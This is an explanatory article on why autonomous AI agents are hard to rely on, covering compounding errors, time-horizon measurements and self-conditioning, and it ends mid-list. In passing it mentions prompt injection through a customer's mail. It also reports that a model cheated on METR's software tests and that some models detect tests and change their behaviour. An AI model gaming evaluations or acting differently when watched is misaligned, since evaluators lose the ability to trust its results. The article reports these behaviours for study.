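# Why autonomous AI agents are hard to rely on: compounding errors, prompt injection and untrustworthy evaluation

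## What is an autonomous agent, and what does it mean to rely on one?

An autonomous AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that uses software tools to carry out a task in a series of actions, with little human checking along the way. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and other people use them to search the web, fill in forms or deal with customers. An agent's mistake can do damage directly, such as by deleting a file or paying out money, while a chatbot's wrong answer does damage only when somebody acts on it. People therefore need to know more than what an agent can do before they decide whether to depend on it.

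### The agent loop

A travel company might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the booking, issues a refund if the fare rules allow one and writes a reply. Each request might take about 20 steps, because customers forget their booking numbers, ask about two trips at once or have paid partly by voucher.

The mechanism behind this is a simple loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described it for Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work, and the refund agent would run in the same way:

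1. A program puts together a text, the prompt. For the refund agent it holds the company's instructions, a description of each available tool and the customer's mail.
2. The program converts the prompt into tokens (whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words) and passes them to the model, which produces new tokens one after another.
3. Turned back into text, the new tokens are either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to fetch a certain booking. The model cannot open the booking database itself. The program makes the call and appends the result to the prompt as more text.
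4. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call.

One pass through this loop is a step. The scaffold, which many developers call the harness, is the software around the model that supplies the tools and memory and keeps the loop running.

Codex sends the whole history again at every step, so each new prompt begins with the previous one. At step 15, the refund agent works from the text of the 14 earlier steps, including any mistakes in them and everything the customer wrote. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes, which can fill the window. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version and continues from that. If the shorter version leaves out the customer's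 second booking, the agent has to find it again or will miss it.

### How developers test an agent

Developers mostly measure agents with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a defined starting point and a criterion for success. A grader, which can be a program, a second model or a person, decides whether an attempt meets the criterion. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes the record of what an agent wrote and did from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent finishes. For example, an agent that says it has booked a flight has succeeded only if the reservation is in the database.

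The benchmark closest to the refund agent is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has a retail part and an airline part. The airline agent gets a written company policy and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. It has 13 tools, six of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer. The agent can take at most 30 actions, counting both tool calls and replies. The grader checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed.

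This makes grading quick and objective, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy forbids, and still pass. They also examined 36 failed retail conversations by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In 55% of them the agent filled in a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong information, in 25% it misjudged what the rules required, and in 19% it handled only part of a request. For the travel company, these failures would be a refund to the wrong card, a refund on a fare that excludes refunds, and a reply that omits the second trip.

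Anthropic points out that a benchmark score measures the model and its scaffold together, so the same model can score differently in other software. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) add that a test also measures the wording of the prompt and the model's settings, and that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness. They also argue that one correct output proves nothing about an agent, and compare this to aircraft, which we trust because they fly repeatedly and in all weather.

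### Capability and reliability

The usual benchmark result is an average success rate, which measures capability. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent succeeds, and how bad its failures are. The two can differ because an agent does not behave the same way every time. Models normally choose each token partly at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that even with this randomness switched off, rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on the server can change the output, and one changed token early on can lead to a different tool call.

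Suppose that the refund agent handles a certain kind of request correctly 90% of the time, and that the runs are independent of each other. Two measures then give very different pictures of it:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With a success rate of p it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.9 and k = 8 this is 99.999999%.
- pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which equals p^k. For the same agent pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

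Code-generation researchers were using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, before there were many agents. It suits their work because a programmer can generate eight solutions, run the tests and keep the one that passes. A travel company issuing refunds has to get each one right the first time. If its agent handles a request correctly 90% of the time, the chance that eight customers with the same request all get the right treatment is 43%. Raising that to 99% would take a success rate of nearly 99.9% on a single request. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for this sort of work. *CAST* (2026), on the training of tool-calling agents, still reports τ-bench results with it.

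Nobody knows p, so testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k). For example, four runs form six possible pairs. If three of the runs succeeded, three of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 50%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

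An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or fails unpredictably. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its average chance of solving the same task eight times in a row (pass^8) was below 25%. If every task had a 61% chance of success on each try, pass^8 would have been about 2%. If the agent had always solved the same 61% of tasks and always failed the others, pass^8 would have been 61%. The measured value lies between these extremes because the agent consistently solved some tasks, consistently failed others, and had mixed results on many. GPT-4o is long out of date, but the distinction applies to any agent. Rabanser and colleagues consider an agent with a fixed set of failures far more manageable than one with the same average that may fail anywhere. If the refund agent fails only on group bookings, the company can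 send those to its staff.

Repeated runs show only whether an agent is consistent. Rabanser and colleagues, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, count three more properties as part of reliability. A robust refund agent still works when a customer words the request differently or the booking system returns dates in a new format. A predictable agent gives some warning when it is likely to be wrong, such as a low stated confidence. The third property is a limit on the harm its failures cause. Misfiling a receipt and refunding a stranger each count as one failed task, but refunding a stranger is worse for the company.

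Engineers have an older and stricter definition of reliability: the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a specified period and under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition applies unchanged to agents. It presupposes agreement on what counts as a failure, but people may disagree about whether the refund agent has failed if it pays the right amount after skipping the identity check. It also presupposes a known range of demands, and customers can write anything. It requires stable operating conditions too, while fare rules, software and customers' habits all change. Any single figure for an agent's reliability therefore depends on assumptions about the work the agent will be given, and these deserve as much scrutiny as the figure.

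### Assistance and full automation

Whether 90% is good enough depends on what happens to the output. Say the travel company receives 500 refund requests a day. If the agent drafts each response for an employee to approve, the employee loses time on about 50 bad drafts, and customers notice only the ones the employee misses. If the agent pays refunds and replies on its own, about 50 customers a day receive the wrong amount or a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want agents to meet a higher standard of reliability as they become more autonomous. They credit human review with the wide adoption of coding assistants that were far from dependable.

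Reviewers can miss errors. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a system's results without enough scrutiny, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A draft refund can also look entirely correct but be based on the wrong booking, and the employee would find the error only by repeating the search. Review offers protection when errors are visible in the output, or when checking takes much less work than doing the task.

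A company that relies on an AI system without reviewing its output answers for the result. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an Air Canada customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its policy ruled out such claims. The airline argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked elsewhere. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot only gave information, but an agent with access to the payment system could have made transactions based on the same mistake.

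People can supervise an agent more or less closely. *Long-Horizon Autonomy*, an online survey of the field, lists five levels: the agent suggests and a person approves each action; the person reviews at milestones; the person reviews afterwards; the agent interrupts only in exceptional cases; or the agent runs in the background and reports significant events. Practice seems to be moving towards more autonomy, at least in programming. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its coding agent Claude Code and its public programming interface. *Long-Horizon Autonomy* reports that, among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. New users let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

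The software vendor Cosmic relays more reassuring figures from the same research: 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. However, these are percentages of individual actions, and a task consists of many. If a refund agent handles each request in 20 steps, the last of which is a payment, then payments make up only 5% of its actions but occur in every task.

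### Three obstacles, and the claim that they are structural

Three obstacles stand between a capable agent and one that a company could leave to work alone:

- Small error rates add up over a long task, so an agent that rarely goes wrong at any single step may still go wrong somewhere in most of its tasks.
- Text that the agent reads while working can take over its behaviour, for instance when a customer's mail contains a command that the agent then follows (an attack known as prompt injection).
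- The tests that should show whether an agent works are often wrong, because of faulty tasks and graders or because the agent earns the score without doing the job.

Calling these obstacles structural means that they follow from how developers build and test agents. The loop feeds the model's own earlier output back to it, including its mistakes. The company's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model as one text. A grader checks something measurable instead of what the company wants, as when τ-bench passes a return that the customer never confirmed. If this is right, developers can't remove the obstacles by fixing individual bugs. They can reword a prompt after a wrong refund, block the wording of a known attack or correct a faulty test question, but the same causes will produce new failures.

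The International AI Safety Report offers some support for the claim. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* states that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, and that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before harm occurs. heise online mentions prompt injection as a way around safeguards that are otherwise improving. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* states that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to match. This evidence is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it, since better methods may solve problems that today's methods leave unsolved.

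The claim can also be wrong about one obstacle and right about another. Error rates might fall faster than tasks grow longer. A different system design might prevent a customer's mail from ever triggering a payment, however the model interprets it, and more careful testing might produce scores that buyers can trust. A broader objection is that reliability needs no separate attention because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that never fails is trivially consistent, but reply that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks. The dispute is therefore about how quickly failures will disappear as models improve, and whether a company can tolerate the ones that remain.

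## How does a small error rate add up over a long task?

The longer a task is, the lower the error rate per step a company can tolerate. Suppose the refund agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the refund. A request takes 20 steps, so the chance of a correct refund is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%, and almost one customer in five gets a wrong result. If the agent gets 99.9% of its steps right, about 98% of customers receive the correct refund.

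### From steps to tasks

In general, an agent that succeeds at each step with probability p completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. This is the same calculation as for pass^k, with steps in place of attempts. Setting p^n equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task on which the agent still reaches the target:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can handle tasks of about 69 steps if it has to complete half of them, 22 steps if it has to complete 80%, and only one step if it has to complete 99%. At 99.9% per step, the three lengths are about 693, 223 and 10. Making a tenth as many errors therefore allows tasks about ten times as long, whatever the target. High targets still require a very low error rate. To get 99% of its 20-step requests right, the refund agent could make only one mistake in about 2,000 steps. An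 agent that needs 300 tool calls for a task would complete about 5% of its tasks at 99% per step and 74% at 99.9%.

The formula assumes that steps are independent, that every step of every request has the same chance of a mistake, and that a single mistake fails the whole task. The refund agent wouldn't fit these assumptions exactly. It is more likely to make a mistake on a booking paid partly by voucher than on a simple cancellation, and if it opens the wrong booking, it may notice that the name doesn't match and search again. Both the uneven difficulty and the chance of recovery make p^n too pessimistic about long tasks. Researchers have to measure how success falls as tasks get longer to find out how pessimistic it is.

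### How METR measures time horizons

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing tasks, because one model may write in one step the code that another writes in ten. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group, instead measures tasks by how long they take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time human experts typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR explains in a summary with the same title (2025) that it looks at task length because agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills that single steps require.

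METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which it publishes its results, describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that a few very slow attempts affect less. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates.
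2. It runs the agent six times on each task. A program scores the runs, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and again at 80%.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who already knows the code could be much quicker. METR also counts only coherent pieces of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

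The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, as cited in Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* METR's first figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours at 50%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and 4 hours on METR's 80% chart, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

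| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at most about 25% |

These estimates have wide margins of error. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose to 3 hours 34 minutes, with a confidence interval from about two hours to eight. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has so few tasks that long. METR (2026) also found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which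 the model had cheated. The Decoder gives the range as 11.3 to over 270 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest evaluations, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that called for judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

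A horizon therefore depends on the kind of work as well as the model. Naam compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of agents. He finds that those agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% threshold because people who need dependable software can't use a program that fails half the time. He points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Estimating the 99% horizon therefore requires extending a curve beyond the range that METR has measured well, and the estimate depends on which curve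 is chosen.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the simplest curve in May 2025. He borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant for each minute of human working time. If h is that rate, the chance of completing a task of length t is

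S(t) = exp(−h × t)

This is p^n with the task cut into very small equal steps. It makes the same assumptions but doesn't require deciding what counts as a step. An hour's work has the same chance of success whether one treats it as one task or as six consecutive ten-minute tasks.

Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 81% of two-hour tasks and about 66% of four-hour tasks.

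The horizon for any success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon for a success rate q. Ord used this formula to calculate how quickly horizons shrink as the required success rate rises. Compared with the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is about 1/3 as long, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of just under four hours at 80%, about ten minutes at 99% and about one minute at 99.9%.

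Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, though his has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He predicted that the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 0.32, and it was 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. He offered constant hazard as a rough default and said that systematic departures from it would be informative. He said that if it held, it would suggest that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

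The human results already looked different. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so with a constant hazard their success rate would have been 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, but his own rule is to square it.) Ord thought that people might be better at repairing failed parts of a task. He also thought the result could arise because METR's curve combines people of different ability, and the ablest account for more of the successes as tasks get longer.

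### Hamilton's correction

Hamilton (2026) doubted that a hazard would stay constant, because in other fields it rarely does. People are more likely to die in infancy than in the years after it, and the risk rises again in old age. In January 2026 he refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as time passes:

S(t) = exp(−(t/L)^k)

L sets the length of task that the agent can manage, and k sets how the hazard changes during the task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

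Every model that Hamilton tested had a k below 1. For the strongest models, k was between about 0.6 and 0.9, and for the human testers it was about 0.37. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard drops by about a quarter if k is 0.6 and by about a third if k is 0.37. Better models had a lower hazard overall, but Hamilton found no connection between a model's size and its k. He cautions that he estimated two related numbers from limited data, especially for the weak early models that failed almost every task.

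Ord accepted the correction on 4 February 2026 because k came out significantly below 1 for every model, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. He describes the models' values as clustering around 0.6, at the lower end of Hamilton's range. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. A low, human-like k would produce that pattern, yet the model's estimated k was close to that of other models. Ord suspects the discrepancy is noise.

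A constant hazard also seems too pessimistic for the agents in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete real research tasks inside the company. In October they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length squares the success rate, so the second figure would be 21%. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 31%. In March the two success rates were 23% and 13%. For the longer tasks that month, a constant hazard predicts 5% and the Weibull curve predicts 11%. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times, and the longer tasks may be different in kind.

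### How long is the 99% horizon?

If the hazard falls as a task goes on, an agent succeeds more often on long tasks and less often on short ones than it would with a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon. Short tasks suffer because more of the risk comes at the beginning.

A third candidate is METR's own curve, which statisticians call log-logistic. On this curve, each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of failure by a constant factor. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) corresponds to a factor of about 1.8. The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

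| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 94% | 86% | 90% |
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| 99.9% horizon | 1 minute | under 1 second | 15 seconds |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves agree on the success rate for 24-hour tasks but give very different 99% horizons. The size of that gap is uncertain. With METR's average slope, the log-logistic 99% horizon is about six times the Weibull one. Ord puts the ratio at 20, which would make the log-logistic horizon about 12 minutes. Hamilton found differences of ten to a hundred times at the strictest success rates. The Weibull horizon is also sensitive to k. If k were 0.9, the upper end of Hamilton's range for the strongest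 models, the Weibull 99% horizon would be six and a half minutes instead of 37 seconds.

Suppose an employee takes ten minutes to process a refund request, and refunds resemble METR's software tasks, which is doubtful. If an agent handled 500 requests a day, the same METR headline figure of a 12-hour horizon could mean about 5 mistakes a day under constant hazard, 12 under the log-logistic curve or 26 under the Weibull curve. An employee would need about 50 minutes a day to redo 5 refunds and more than four hours to redo 26, plus the time to find the mistakes among the 500.

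The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton compared the log-logistic and Weibull curves on 14 models, and each fitted better for seven of them, though a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. Most of the evidence lies in the middle of the range, where the curves almost coincide. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart on easy tasks, where failures are rare, could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and short tasks might differ in kind from long ones anyway. If 1% of the short tasks were faulty and impossible to pass, no agent could score above 99% on them.

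Hamilton and Ord both find the Weibull curve a somewhat more plausible account of how agents fail. Hamilton thinks the logistic curve makes errors on easy tasks vanish too fast, because real systems keep a background rate of random failure. But the Weibull curve also has odd consequences. A person with a 12-hour horizon and the human k of 0.37 would have a 99% horizon of about half a second, which is barely enough time to read the instruction. That figure is too implausible to plan around, and it is a reason to distrust the 37 seconds as well. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", even though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

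METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons. That could be true under any of these curves, so it doesn't make the starting point of the high-success horizons any less uncertain.

### Why the hazard might fall

Hamilton interprets the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. An agent that has found the right files and got a first test to pass has learned something about the job that it can use to correct later mistakes. On this view, the lower k for humans means that people are better at overcoming problems, so someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails afterwards.

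The same curve can arise without any recovery if some tasks are harder than others. If the refund agent never makes a mistake on half of its requests and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, its average is 99% per step. It would succeed on 83% of 20-step requests, close to the 82% that p^n gives for a uniform 99%. If requests took 200 steps, it would succeed on 51%, while the formula gives 13%. By step 200, nearly all the runs still without a mistake are easy requests, so the average hazard is almost zero, even though the agent is as likely to slip on a hard request as it was at step 1. Ord noted in a footnote to his original paper that the hazard could be constant for each task even if the average was not.

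METR's results show that its tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon at the time, a GPT-5 agent succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on every task, it would have passed all six runs on only one task in 64. The success rates of OpenAI's agents also varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

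So a mixture of easy and hard tasks probably accounts for at least part of the falling hazard. It is unclear how much of the fall is due to recovery, because Hamilton inferred the hazard by comparing shorter tasks with longer ones and did not observe when a run went wrong. As he points out, longer tasks in METR's data also tend to be harder, so an agent may fail a long task because of one hard part, regardless of the number of steps.

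The travel company's best response depends on why the hazard falls. If some requests are easier than others, it should send the hard kinds to its staff, as with the group bookings. If the agent repairs its own mistakes, the company gains more by helping it notice them, such as with a message that shows the passenger's name before each payment.

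## Why does one mistake make the next more likely?

The formula p^n assumes that an agent's steps are independent, but each step works from text and files that earlier steps produced. If the refund agent opens the wrong booking at step 4, the fare rules it looks up at step 6 and the amount it calculates at step 9 will be wrong too, even if it makes no new mistake.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that such a carried-over mistake can persist. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to number 400 records as it processed them, and it didn't miscount once in 20 runs. Serval then altered one of the model's earlier replies so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs of this test, the model was still counting from the wrong number 20 steps later. When Serval put the correct count in front of each new message, the model returned to it within two steps.

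People carry mistakes over from one step to the next too, but a language model can also make new, separate mistakes because its history contains earlier ones. For example, an agent that has misread two dates may become more likely to misread a third.

### The running-sum experiment

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail at long tasks even when they don't have to plan or remember anything from training. The researchers gave each model a list of five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

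All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit a near-perfect start.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right, so a carried-over mistake did not count twice. Accuracy still declined as the task went on, which means the models were making new mistakes more often.

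The decline in accuracy had two possible causes. Models tend to do worse as their input gets longer, whatever it contains (long-context degradation), and they might also do worse when it contains their own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier replies were correct, any decline since turn 1 had to come from length. Any further drop when some replies were wrong came from the mistakes.

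Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, which after a series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer. Those with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct. But they still got worse as the researchers planted more mistakes in the history, so size did not prevent self-conditioning.

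Qwen3 models trained to write out their reasoning before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether none, some or all of their earlier answers were wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may make it less likely to continue patterns in the preceding text. The software also removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each time. The written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

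Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured how many additions each model could do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six.

Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns. A run counted as a failure from its first mistake, so seeing earlier mistakes could only make the model do worse in runs that had already failed. Likewise, if one mistake always spoiled a refund, self-conditioning wouldn't change the refund agent's success rate. Self-conditioning matters when the agent can still recover, or when it handles several customers in one session and a mistake with the first affects the others.

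Self-conditioning is harder to measure in ordinary agent work, where people can disagree about which step was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that repeated or built on earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These percentages don't measure how many of the runs would have succeeded without it.

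### Later tests

Later experiments confirm that mistakes in a model's history make it less accurate, but suggest that reasoning may not fully prevent this. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check these before solving it themselves. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%. The open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 17.5% on one set of competition maths problems. On each of four such sets, GPT-5 lost at most about six percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro at most about four, though each set had only 10 to 21 problems.

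On most of the tests, the effect remained even when the researchers told the model that the earlier solution was wrong. They also used a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24, because it let them compare the structure of different solutions. After reading wrong solutions, the models made attempts that were more similar to those solutions than their unaided attempts were.

In the running-sum experiment, the wrong answers belonged to earlier turns, and the reasoning models seem to have ignored them. Cheng and colleagues instead gave the model wrong answers to the same problem it had to solve, in many cases written by another model, and asked it to read them. A refund agent is in a similar position when it retries a failed search, but when it moves on to a new customer, it is closer to the situation that Sinha and colleagues studied.

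Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the conversation as if the model had given them and the user had not objected, then asked the same question again. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse on spatial maths and 40% worse on coding. The model had already failed each coding problem once, so the 40% figure applies to difficult problems. Performance dropped by more than another 14% when the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

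Some training methods can reduce the problem. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning on conversations with planted mistakes, and their models did 43–60% better when the history contained mistakes than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, instead trained models to imitate examples of corrected mistakes. These models did not improve significantly, and they often repeated a mistake right after identifying it. Both results fit the idea that rewarding correct answers makes a model less likely to continue a pattern of mistakes.

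Long chains of steps don't always fail. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's fingerprint, in 196 tool calls that depended on one another. The paper presents this as evidence against the pessimism of Sinha and colleagues. Sampling several answers made the arithmetic reliable, so the result shows what a model can do with that support.

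### Does a shorter history help?

If old mistakes cause new ones, a developer might delete old text from the model's context. Sinha and colleagues tried this by showing the model only its most recent turns, and it continued the task for longer. Their task suits this method unusually well because the latest reply contains the running total, which is all the model needs from earlier turns.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) got the opposite result with nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The models had to keep several account balances up to date, follow a changing variable or make a series of edits to a string. Their success fell more steeply with the number of steps when Mittal shortened the history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the text. A simpler explanation is that shortening the history removed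 earlier work that the models still needed.

The same difficulty arises after a failed tool call. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed, but points out that clearing the failure from the history also discards the information about why it happened. If the refund agent's search fails because the booking number is missing a digit, the agent needs that information before it tries again.

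Extra text can also cause errors even when it contains no mistakes. When Serval inserted irrelevant material before each record, the counter that had never failed before went wrong in all 20 runs. The model's accuracy in adding two numbers from the current record hardly changed. Length therefore seems to harm information carried from step to step much more than work on the current record, at least in this one small model working without reasoning.

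### Damage that travels through files

An agent can also pass on its mistakes through the files it edits. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, studied this at Microsoft Research with real documents from 52 fields, such as accounts, recipes, subtitles and sheet music. Judging thousands of edits by hand would have been expensive, so they used edits that can be undone:

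1. The model carries out an instruction, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file for each type of expense.
2. In a new session, the model carries out the reverse instruction and merges the files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original. It ignores harmless changes, such as writing 200 g as 0.2 kg, but lowers the score if content is missing or wrong.
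4. The next pair of edits starts from the document as the model left it, damage included.

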